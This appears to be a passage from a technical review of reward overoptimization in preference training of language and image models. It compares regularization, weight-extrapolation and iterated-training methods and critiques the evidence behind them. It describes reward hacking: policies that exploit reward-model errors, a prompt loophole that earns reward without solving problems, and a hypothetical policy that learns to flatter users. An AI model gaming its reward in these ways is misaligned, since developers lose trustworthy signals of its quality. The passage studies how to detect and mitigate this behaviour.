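| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
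| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, with resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points in three of the four models trained with GRPO, but made no real difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The table does not include the spread across random seeds.

For Pythia 1B, the researchers tried a range of fixed penalty strengths, and none matched the resets. Keeping the original reference but lowering the penalty in steps (λ/2, λ/3 and so on) closed some of the gap. They attribute the rest of the gap to the new reference, which holds the policy near the good region it found in the previous round. That explanation could be right even if flatness were irrelevant.

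Two of the Pythia runs come close to the comparison needed to test the fragility hypothesis. One used resets and a penalty strength of 0.3, and the other used no resets and a strength of 0.06. After 1,200 updates their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. Measuring the sharpness of both policies at that point would have been a fair test, but the published sharpness curve covers only a run with resets. Resets also led to higher gold reward at the same Bradley-Terry loss, so a more accurate proxy, as measured by that loss, can't fully explain the improvement.

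Resets changed little for DPO. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because DPO has no reward model and therefore no sharp reward maxima for a policy to find. But DPO fits an implicit reward, and Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO also leads to overoptimization. Another possible reason is that DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, while GRPO learns from responses generated by the current policy.

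### Results of penalizing the gradient directly

To test explicit gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the final policies. The experiment could therefore detect a policy exploiting the reward model's mistakes, but not one exploiting GPT-4.1 Nano's own biases. The table shows win rates against reference responses, each measured at a checkpoint selected by early stopping.

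| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every model size. For the 1.5B model, the researchers ran the whole pipeline three times, each time with a new starting model and reward model. The win rates were 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2% with gradient regularization, and 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% with a KL penalty. Gradient regularization won by 1.6 to 3.2 points each time, but win rates varied far more between runs than between these two methods. With the most accurate of the three reward models, however, resets did best, at 42.4%.

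The mathematics experiments produced larger differences. The next table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved when the training reward came from either a rule that checks the answer or the 1.5B judge. Both setups also rewarded correct formatting. The figures for the 0.5B model are means and standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
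| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 72.9 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 ± 1.0 | 75.7 | 41.0 ± 2.8 | 67.8 |

When scored by the judge, the unregularized 1.5B model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, a clear case of overoptimization, while the regularized model rose to 67.8%. The 0.5B results are better supported, and the gap there between 41.0% and 24.2% is several standard deviations wide. The researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty for these tasks, so a different KL penalty might have done better.

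When the reward comes from the answer-checking rule, the results are less clearly evidence about reward errors. On GSM8K, the unregularized 0.5B policy earned more reward for formatting and less for correctness than the regularized one. Ackermann and colleagues regard this as a kind of reward hacking, though the policy could not exploit either part of the reward on its own.

They make a similar argument about MATH, a harder set of problems, where a 1.5B model reached 57.6% with gradient regularization and 54.8% without it. On the hardest fifth of question types, accuracy without regularization peaked at 15.2% after 250 updates and ended at 14.3%, while accuracy with regularization rose to 16.2%. The researchers conclude that the unregularized policy had begun to concentrate on easy questions. But that policy also got worse on three of the other four groups, including the second easiest, where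 its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 73.9%. This looks more like training becoming unstable than like a policy exploiting its reward.

The experiment most relevant to reward accuracy again used Reddit summaries, with a 0.5B model and the gold reward model. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own summaries was lower with stronger regularization, and with strong regularization it fell below its starting value. The researchers never saw this with a KL penalty or with resets. Because they set the regularization strength themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than curves that move together within one run. As described earlier, though, the loss can also fall because the policy's summaries are more alike.

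### Flatter rewards for image generators

Kim and Sim, whose study of image generators linked sharp rewards to lower scores from other preference models, also built a training method on the idea. It perturbs both the generated image x and the generator's weights w. If r is the proxy reward, the two changes are

δ = −ρ ∇ₓr / ‖∇ₓr‖
ε = −ρ′ ∇ᵥᵥr / ‖∇ᵥᵥr‖

where ∇ₓ and ∇ᵥᵥ are gradients with respect to the image and the weights. Each change covers a fixed distance, ρ or ρ′, in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Training then maximizes the score of the altered image from the altered generator, r(x(w + ε) + δ). The change to the weights is SAM applied to a reward.

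Kim and Sim added this to four existing methods for training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a reward. The proxy reward was HPSv2, a model of human preferences. The table shows scores from ImageReward, a different preference model that they did not use in training.

| Training method | No perturbation | Image only | Weights only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRaFT | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
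| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

Perturbing the weights alone helped in every row, although for DRTune the gain was tiny and the score from PickScore, another independent preference model, fell slightly. The paper gives conflicting figures for DRTune with both perturbations. One table gives 0.903, which agrees with the text, but another gives 1.452.

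The largest gain probably came because perturbing the weights helped AlignProp train better, not because it reduced overoptimization. An overoptimized generator should have a high proxy score and low scores elsewhere, but AlignProp without perturbation had low scores on everything, which suggests it had trained poorly. Perturbation raised its proxy score too, from 25.12 to 31.56.

The DRaFT results come closer to true overfitting, though the effect is mild. On one set of test prompts, ordinary training raised the proxy from 24.02 to 25.59 while PickScore fell from 21.02 to 20.96. Training with both perturbations raised the proxy to 26.67 and PickScore to 21.12.

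Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images from two larger generators, with and without their method. Participants preferred the images made with the method in roughly 57% to 68% of choices, depending on the generator and on whether they were judging appearance or fit to the prompt. Kim and Sim treat this only as supporting evidence because the study was too small to be conclusive.

The method may also work partly by keeping the generator closer to its original state. For ReFL, it reduced FID, a standard measure of the distance between the trained and original generators' images, from 76 to 49. For DRTune, FID rose slightly, from 89 to 93, so this effect can't explain every gain.

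### An outside test with a lasting loophole

Nobody appears to have repeated the 32-perturbation measurement on another model, but Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) independently tested gradient regularization in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They used it and SAM as baselines for their own method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. They measured the true reward on held-out problems without the loophole.

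| Training | Best true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Their method | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization and SAM doubled the true reward after one pass, but after two passes both policies had collapsed as completely as the ordinary one. Deng and colleagues' own method, which restricts each update to directions that the weights took during a short period of training on clean examples, avoided this collapse. The runs' best scores were very similar, so a developer who could have stopped each run at its best score would have gained little from any of the methods.

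This is a single experiment, which Deng and colleagues call preliminary. They used the same learning rate for every method, twice the rate Ackermann and colleagues chose for gradient regularization, and better settings might have delayed the collapse longer. Still, the result matches what the two-response example predicts when the exploit's lead is too small for the penalty to stop it. Ackermann and colleagues also seem to have become more cautious. The conference listing of their paper is titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but the current version replaces "Prevents" with "Mitigates".

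A short training run can make a method that only delays reward hacking look as if it prevents it. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a policy's sampled responses exploit the reward. The same starting policy can reach that point at very different times under different training settings. The AlpacaFarm runs ended after 500 or 1,000 updates, so they would miss an onset delayed until update 1,500.

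### Other explanations for the gains

In Ackermann and colleagues' three AlpacaFarm pipelines, runs with gradient regularization reached their stopping points after 22, 9 and 17 minutes, compared with 30, 41 and 20 minutes for runs with a KL penalty. The runs with gradient regularization also used a higher learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁶. These results are evidence against the idea that gradient regularization helps only by slowing training down, so that the policy has less time to find an exploit.

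An effect on the size or steadiness of the updates is harder to rule out. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show how much step size alone can matter. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with an answer checker that also accepted a particular wrong answer. The model was small enough to compute the exact probability of every possible answer, and they repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

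When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, a learning rate of 0.001 raised the share of wrong answers among accepted answers by an average of 3 percentage points. A rate of 0.003 raised it by 60 points, although both policies earned almost the maximum reward. When the checker accepted the wrong answer on only one problem, that answer became rarer in all ten seeds at the three lowest learning rates and more common in all ten at the two highest. A regularizer that changes the effective step size could therefore change how much a policy hacks even if flatness had no effect. To separate the effects of step size and flatness, a researcher would have to tune the step size of the unregularized policy just as carefully. Ackermann and colleagues tried more than one learning rate for each method, but only over a narrow range.

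One of their own ablations raises another doubt about the mechanism, because the version that follows the theory most closely did not work best. In theory, the gradient at the perturbed weights should be computed from new responses generated by the perturbed policy. Their method reuses the old responses, which makes g₂ slightly wrong. When they generated new ones for Pythia 1B, the best result over four penalty strengths was 53.0%, compared with 58.4% for reusing the old ones. Correcting the old responses by importance sampling gave 54.6%. The researchers suggest that new responses make the gradient noisier, and each figure comes from one seed. All three figures are also below the 62.2% that the same model reached on the same task with an ordinary KL penalty, though the ablation runs may have differed in length or other settings.

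Flatness can also have benefits unrelated to reward errors. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) added SAM to GRPO to try to stop training from narrowing the range of solutions a model produces. It used mathematics problems with an automatic check of the final answer. With a 1.5-billion-weight model and three seeds, the success rate of single attempts was about the same with SAM (15.2%) as without it (15.6%). SAM raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.8% to 67.3%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Ackermann and colleagues' policies may have benefited similarly, by continuing to explore good solutions for longer.

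*Flat-RLVR* also measures fragility directly. Kim and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the trained weights, scaled to the size of those weights, and measured how much the training loss rose on a fixed batch of responses. The loss rose by 0.443 for the ordinary model and by 0.060 for the one trained with SAM. Both had learned from the same answer check, which leaves much less room for exploitation than a learned reward model does, and both solved about the same number of problems at the first attempt. A tester relying on this measurement would have found the ordinary model seven times as fragile and might have suspected it of exploiting its reward.

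## Interpolating and extrapolating between checkpoints

Noise tests move a policy's weights in random directions. Researchers can also move the weights in the direction that training took, along a straight line through the starting checkpoint θ₀ and the trained checkpoint θ₁:

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀)

The starting model is at t = 0 and the trained policy is at t = 1. Values between 0 and 1 give interpolated models, and values above 1 give extrapolated models, whose weights move further in the same direction. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model Storm-7B broke down when extrapolated by only 10%, and suggests that it had probably overfit its reward model.

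### What the line tests

Averaging the weights of two good networks does not always give another good one. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give correct outputs, but their average is (0, 0), which makes the output zero. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if performance stays high all along the straight line between their weights. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) describes linear mode connectivity as an empirical observation about models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

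Preference training often changes the weights very little, which makes a smooth path between checkpoints more likely. In Zephyr, a public model with 7 billion weights, Zheng and colleagues found that DPO changed a typical weight by about 0.000006, roughly a thirtieth of the change from the previous fine-tuning stage.

The line differs from random noise because training chose its direction to raise the reward. Writing Δ for θ₁ − θ₀, and using the gradient g and the curvature matrix C from earlier, a small extrapolation by a fraction α of Δ gives

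J(θ₁ + αΔ) ≈ J(θ₁) + α g·Δ − ½α² ΔᵀCΔ

The slope term, g·Δ, averages to zero under Gaussian noise but remains when the weights move along the line through two checkpoints. If training stopped early, g·Δ is usually positive, so extrapolation raises the reward at first. The result therefore depends on how much training was left to do as well as on how sharp the maximum is.

The line also covers only one direction out of billions. A policy at a very sharp maximum could look flat on this test if Δ happens to be perpendicular to the steep directions. Even repeating the same training run would give a different line. Ramé and colleagues trained policies from the same start, changing only the order of the prompts, and found that the policies' weights had moved in nearly perpendicular directions.

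The line avoids the rescaling objection. If we rescale θ₀ and θ₁ in the same way, the models along the line compute the same functions as before. In the two-weight network, for example, the product halfway from (1, 0.5) to (1, 1) is 0.75, and it stays 0.75 if we multiply the first weight by 10 and divide the second by 10 at both ends.

### Sliding back towards the starting model

WARP, short for weight averaged rewarded policies, is a training method from Google DeepMind that uses interpolation to limit how far a policy drifts. Ramé and colleagues applied it to the language model Gemma in three stages:

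1. They trained two policies separately with a KL penalty. The reference model was a running average of each policy's own weights instead of the starting model.
2. They merged the two policies into one, which earned a higher reward than either.
3. They slid the merged policy back towards the starting model, testing several values of t between 0 and 1.

As t decreased, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both fell, but the KL divergence fell proportionally faster. At the same KL divergence, the interpolated policies received more reward than the two original runs had during training.

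A short calculation explains part of this trade-off. KL divergence is zero at the starting model and never negative, so for small t it grows in proportion to t², while the reward grows roughly in proportion to t. If these approximations held up to t = 1, a policy at t = 0.3 would keep 30% of its reward gain with only 9% of the KL divergence. This would also be true of a policy that had learned to flatter its users, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the reward is right. The calculation doesn't explain why interpolated policies beat earlier checkpoints, which also had low KL divergence. Ramé and colleagues cite work suggesting that interpolation recovers general features from pretraining that fine-tuning had lost.

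A smooth path shows that the policy does not break down between its starting and trained weights, and that a developer can undo part of the training without repeating it. It can't show that the reward is accurate, because the true reward might peak partway along. Suppose the gold reward along the line follows the curve that Gao and colleagues found, with distance measured as the square root of KL divergence, and training has gone twice as far as the peak. The policy's gold reward is then 61% of the maximum, and sliding back to t = 0.5 would recover the rest, even though the proxy reward could fall smoothly all the way back.

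Ramé and colleagues did not measure a gold reward. They had trained against the largest reward model available, so they had no stronger one to check against, and they acknowledge that theirs is accurate only at low KL divergence. They did compare their policies with other language models. They repeated the procedure five times, each time starting from the interpolated policy at t = 0.3. The trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence improved every time, but the policy's preference score against Mixtral rose from 0.13 to 0.18 over three rounds and then slipped to 0.16 and 0.17. This drop is too small to count as a decline, but the later gains in proxy reward brought no visible improvement in the preference score.

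### Going past the trained policy

Zheng and colleagues call their extrapolation method ExPO. It replaces the trained weights with

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

so α is t − 1, and α = 0.1 makes the total weight change 10% larger. Their reasoning is that if the weights have moved only a little and quality has risen along the way, it should keep rising for a while in the same direction. In the models they interpolated, quality as judged by two reward models did rise steadily from t = 0 to t = 1.

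The researchers applied ExPO to twelve public models with 1.8 billion to 70 billion weights. Developers had trained five with DPO on fixed data, two with iterative DPO (several rounds of DPO, usually with new responses each time) and five with reinforcement learning. For each model, the researchers tried α from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and kept the value that led to the highest scores from a separate reward model on responses to 1,000 prompts.

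All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's. Their length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers, rose by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. For seven of the twelve, the best α was 0.5, the highest value tested, so their true best value may be higher.

To see how training affects the limit, Zheng and colleagues trained their own versions of Zephyr with DPO for 10%, 20% and 40% of the usual 478 steps, and used the public model as the fully trained version. The table shows scores before and after extrapolation. The reward again comes from the separate reward model, which was not used in training.

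| Share of full training | Best α | Reward | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8.0 | 3.97 → 6.57 | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.70 → 6.95 | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.77 → 6.75 | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 6.16 → 6.52 | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |

The best α fell from 8 to 0.3 as training went on. This does not necessarily mean that the model became more fragile, because α is a multiple of the weight change so far, which is larger in longer runs. If the weights moved the same distance in every step, the best points would be at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.3 times the distance covered by full training, with no steady decline. However, real training probably doesn't move the weights at a constant rate, and the paper does not give distances for the partly trained models.

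When α was too large, scores dropped sharply and responses became abnormally long, with some models producing gibberish or failing to stop. A small increase in α could be enough to lower scores substantially. For the 40% model, α = 0.5 was the best value tested, but α = 0.6 was worse than no extrapolation.

### Do small gains reveal learned shortcuts?

The 20% model did better after extrapolation than the fully trained one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer training teaches a model more of the spurious patterns in its data, so Δ points less directly towards real improvement. One such pattern is length. The preferred responses in their data averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277.

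They tested this idea by training first on the pairs in which the preferred response was longest relative to the rejected one. They also varied the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). These runs used 20% of the training data, except where marked in the table. The scores are for a different set of prompts from those in the previous table, and lengths are in tokens.

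| Training | Reward before | Best α | Reward after | Response length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 4.37 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 294 → 567 |
| Default, 40% of data | 5.30 | 0.5 | 5.80 | 407 → 594 |
| Length-biased data | 5.05 | 0.4 | 5.11 | 748 → 875 |
| Length-biased, 40% of data | 4.90 | none | – | 671 |
| Two passes | 4.93 | 0.3 | 5.06 | 338 → 362 |
| Three passes | 4.47 | none | – | 323 |
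| Learning rate × 2 | 5.20 | 0.5 | 5.54 | 374 → 495 |
| Learning rate × 4 | 5.33 | 0.4 | 5.52 | 365 → 434 |
| RMSprop optimizer | 4.88 | 0.4 | 5.08 | 344 → 381 |
| AdaGrad optimizer | 3.42 | 15.0 | 6.25 | 246 → 603 |

The length-biased runs give the best evidence that extrapolation can expose a shortcut, because the researchers knew what the shortcut was. The biased 20% model and the default 40% model had fairly similar rewards before extrapolation (5.05 and 5.30) and similar best values of α. Yet extrapolation raised the biased model's reward by only 0.06, compared with 0.50 for the default model.

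Small gains also occurred without biased data. The RMSprop run used the same data as the default run and produced responses of ordinary length, but its best α was only 0.4 and it gained 0.20. With AdaGrad, which learned very slowly, the best α was 15. A tester who treated a low α as a sign of shortcuts would have reached opposite conclusions about two models that differed only in their optimizer. Growth in response length is also an unreliable sign of shortcuts, since the default model's responses nearly doubled in length while its reward rose by 1.71.

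The amount of training is a weaker explanation for the run with three passes. That run took about 60% as many steps as the fully trained model, but extrapolating by even α = 0.1 made it worse, while the fully trained model still improved at 0.3. Its reward before extrapolation was also lower than after two passes, so repeating the data seems to have done some harm. That would be overfitting to the preference data rather than overoptimization. Zheng and colleagues think instead that the weights had moved too far. Their measurements can't rule this out, because repeated passes may push the weights in a more consistent direction.

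The fully trained model also gives mixed evidence for this idea. If longer training had taught it more shortcuts, it should have gained less than the 40% model. Its ordinary win rate and reward did rise less (3.3 points compared with 5.6, and 0.36 compared with 0.98), but its length-controlled win rate rose more (2.8 points compared with 2.0).

Zheng and colleagues also extrapolated models that other researchers had trained from two starting models, using seven other preference methods. Among the policies that started from Mistral, the one with the highest reward did best at an α of only 0.1, and the one with the lowest reward could not tolerate even that much. The amount of extrapolation a policy could tolerate therefore didn't separate good policies from bad ones.

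### The collapse of Storm-7B

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Storm-7B with three rounds of DPO. In the second and third rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses, a 34-billion-parameter reward model selected the better one, and a penalty discouraged long answers.

Zheng and colleagues report that ExPO caused severe collapse at α = 0.1, the smallest value they used. They mention overfitting as a possible cause, but also that the weights may have moved too far during training for their small-change approximation to hold. They saw similar collapses when they extrapolated from a pretrained model through its first fine-tuned version. That fine-tuning involves no reward model, so a collapse can occur without an overfitted one.

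Storm-7B's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate in Zheng and colleagues' own runs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Storm-7B's developers trained only LoRA's added weights, but a large weight change is a plausible explanation. The starting model is a less likely explanation, because Starling-7B-beta started from the same model as Storm-7B and was one of the twelve models that ExPO improved, with a best α of 0.5.

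Iterative training alone doesn't explain the collapse either. Both iterative DPO models among the twelve did best at α = 0.3, and their length-controlled win rates rose by 2.4 and 1.8 points.

If Storm-7B had overfit its reward model, other measures of its quality should have fallen as its reward rose. They moved in different directions:

| Measure | After one round | After three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
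| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 29.4% | 50.5% |
| MT-Bench, conversation score out of 10 | 6.50 | 7.02 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate on difficult requests | 22.1% | 20.7% |
| GSM8K, math problems solved | 73.7% | 65.8% |

The drop in mathematics could be a sign of overoptimization or of forgetting during training on general chat. The gains are not fully independent evidence of quality, because GPT-4 models judged the conversation tests and GPT-4 had also ranked the responses used to train the reward model.

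Another result from Liu and colleagues is more direct evidence against overoptimization. Using the same reward model to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt raised the final policy's length-controlled win rate from 50.5% to 61.6%. If higher proxy reward already meant lower quality, this selection should have lowered the win rate. The judge may share some of the reward model's mistakes, but by this measure the reward model could still identify better responses, even though extrapolating the policy's weights by 10% degraded the policy.

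### Extrapolating after each round

If repeated rounds of training against a reward model make policies fragile, the best α should shrink from one round to the next. In *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, He, Yuan and Gu (2024) extrapolated a 7-billion-weight model after each round of DPO and started the next round from the result. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where α = 0 means no extrapolation.

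| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After round 1 | 25.35 | 27.41 | 25.30 | 28.23 | 24.40 | 25.52 | 26.57 |
| After round 2 | 29.56 | 28.11 | 29.15 | 29.73 | 28.70 | 29.33 | 30.62 |

The best α rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the highest value tested, whereas growing fragility should have lowered it. But the gain at the best α shrank from 2.9 points to 1.1, so a tester who looked at gains would conclude that the policy had become less tolerant. The scores are also too uneven to locate a best α. In the first round, they fell by almost 4 points between 0.3 and 0.4 and then rose again. If the judge picked a winner for each of the 805 prompts, a win rate near 28% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points.

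The choice of the earlier checkpoint also affects the score. After the second round, He and colleagues started the line at the first-round policy as it was before extrapolation. When they started it at the extrapolated version, the score at α = 0.3 was 27.21 instead of 29.73.

In *Video-Text Dataset Construction from Multi-AI Feedback*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used two rounds of DPO to train models that answer questions about videos, splitting 24,000 preference pairs between the rounds. They extrapolated after each round, trying α from 0.1 to 0.5. In the first round every value helped, and 0.5 was best. In the second the gains were smaller and depended on choosing α well. However, as their algorithm is written, both extrapolations start from the original model, so the second extrapolation spans both rounds and the same α probably moves the weights further.

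### Overshooting a good optimum

A policy can lose quality under extrapolation simply because it was already close to the best point on the line. Suppose training uses the true reward, which follows a parabola along the line. A policy halfway to the peak can double its weight change (α = 1) before its reward starts to fall. A policy that has covered 95% of the distance reaches the peak at α = 0.05, and just past α = 0.1 it scores lower than before extrapolation. The better policy loses quality at a smaller α, even though the true reward has no errors to exploit.

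At α = 0.2 the better policy has lost less than 2% of its reward gain, so a gentle overshoot cannot explain the size of Storm-7B's collapse. But an overshoot can also cause a sudden decline, as it does in the 40% Zephyr model between 0.5 and 0.6.

Limited data can also lead to overshooting. He and colleagues prove a bound on how far their method falls short of the best possible reward. One part of the bound comes from incomplete optimization and is proportional to 1 − α. The other comes from having a finite number of comparisons and is proportional to 1/(1 − α). Raising α from 0 to 0.5 halves the first part and doubles the second. The bound assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so extrapolation can do harm even when the only problem is noise from a small sample.

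Overoptimized policies could also pass the test. If a policy is the exact solution for a KL penalty of strength λ, multiplying its changes in log probability by 1 + α gives the exact solution for a weaker penalty, λ/(1 + α). If those log probabilities depend linearly on the weights, apart from normalization, extrapolating the weights does the same thing and is equivalent to optimizing further against the same proxy.

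In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose λ is 0.005. The policy then writes the good response A about 65% of the time and the overrated response C about 35%, for an average true quality of 0.72. Extrapolating with α = 0.3 raises C's share to 64% and lowers average true quality to 0.58. The proxy reward rises from 0.627 to 0.633, so a tester who tracked only the proxy would conclude that the policy had improved.

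### Comparing policies at equal distance

Because α is relative to each policy's own weight change, the same α can be a much larger step for one policy than for another. Suppose two policies have equally curved maxima, but training moved the weights of one by 1 unit and the other by 4. At α = 0.1 they move a further 0.1 and 0.4 units, and the second policy loses 16 times as much reward. A fairer test would extrapolate both by the same distance ρ, by setting

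α = ρ / ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖

With ρ = 0.2, α would be 0.2 for the first policy and 0.05 for the second, and both would lose the same amount.

A tester could also choose α to give each extrapolated policy the same KL divergence from its trained version. As with noise, this would hide any fragility that consists of large changes in behaviour, so the two comparisons are most useful together.

Stepping backwards by the same amount helps separate curvature from overshooting. If the reward falls equally in both directions, the policy is at a maximum along the line, but if it falls going forward and rises going back, training has passed the peak. A tester with a gold reward model can also check whether the backward step raises the gold reward. A random step of the same length would show whether the policy is unusually sensitive in the direction of training or in every direction.

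Scores on unrelated benchmarks need careful interpretation after extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolation usually amplified the side effects of preference training. Where DPO had improved truthfulness and worsened mathematics performance, extrapolation increased both changes. A lower mathematics score after extrapolation may therefore continue a decline that began during training.

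Storm-7B and Starling-7B-beta would make a good first comparison, since both have public weights and the same starting model. Measuring how far each model's weights moved from that starting model would show whether α = 0.1 was a small step for Storm-7B.

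## Collapse after repeated rounds of preference optimization

Storm-7B, which broke down when Zheng and colleagues moved its weights 10% further, had been through three rounds of training on ranked responses. Several papers report that models trained in rounds eventually get worse, and some call this collapse. These reports don't show that repeated training makes policies fragile, because a policy can get worse with further training without being sensitive to random noise. Such noise barely moves the weights in the direction of the next round of training, so a policy could withstand a large random change and still break down after a much smaller one in that direction.

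### One round of training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe a round as follows:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. Human labellers, or a gold reward model in their place, choose the better response.
3. Developers train a new reward model on these choices, with or without the choices from earlier rounds.
4. They choose a starting point for the next policy, which can be the original fine-tuned model, the latest policy or a mixture of the two.
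5. They train this policy against the new reward model.

Retraining the reward model should correct its mistakes about the kinds of response the policy has begun to write. Iterative DPO usually skips this step and uses the same reward model to rank responses in every round. Each round normally starts from the latest policy and also uses it as the reference model. In self-rewarding training, the policy ranks its own responses.

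### What the reports mean by collapse

The 2024 reports are mostly about answer length. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Storm-7B without the length penalty, and by the third round its answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. Compared with a model trained for a single round of ordinary DPO, it had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (45.5% vs. 29.6%) but a lower score on Arena-Hard (18.1% vs. 22.1%). With the penalty, answers stayed at about 2,000 characters.

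Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, saw the same growth in response length in a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. Part of it appeared within a single round, when replacing ready-made training responses with the model's own raised the average length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Splitting the same amount of data into more rounds still improved peak performance, and stronger starting models had less trouble with length.

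Repeating preference optimization can cause problems of its own. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-weight model a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later cycle, they used DPO, without a reward model, to train the model to prefer its own latest responses to the initial model's. The trait usually persisted or grew, and in some runs it became extreme. By the fourth cycle of one run with the mystical tone, the average sentence was very short and the text was repetitive, although a judge model still rated it fairly coherent.

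Roe and colleagues also measured diversity, using the spread of the model's output probabilities. Diversity rose along with the trait in the early cycles, so a developer watching for a drop would not have seen one then. It later fell in the runs where coherence broke down badly.

Training can also stop working. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the chosen and rejected responses in self-rewarding training became increasingly alike and the gap between their quality scores shrank ninefold, which they argue makes the DPO gradient vanish. Shen and colleagues also found that a model's own response pairs were very similar (0.86 on a similarity scale, compared with 0.64 for ready-made pairs), but they suspect that forcing the model to separate such pairs makes the gradient too large. A developer monitoring the gradient norm would see it fall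 if Wang and colleagues are right and rise if Shen and colleagues are.

*CREAM* (2024) reports that the gains from self-rewarding can shrink after several rounds in models of about 7 billion parameters, and suggests that bias accumulates in the rankings. But *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, repeated rounds can bring stable improvement.

### More rounds can reduce overoptimization

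In the most direct study of overoptimization across rounds, Wolf and colleagues found that it usually decreased. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters for four rounds, mostly against proxy reward models with 70 million parameters. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied preferences for 1,000 instructions per round. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. The researchers then restarted from the original model in every round and trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank each round, and the gold score stayed positive at KL divergences where it had been negative in the first round. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained.

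Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become too predictable for training to find better ones. A comparison run that collected preferences the same way but restarted from the original model improved every round, so the starting point caused the difference.

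Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a policy made by linearly interpolating between the previous round's starting and final weights. These policies improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover. If those seeds' policies had been on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, moving their weights partway back should have removed much of the exploit. This is slight evidence against the fragility hypothesis, although the policies could have relearned the exploit during further training.

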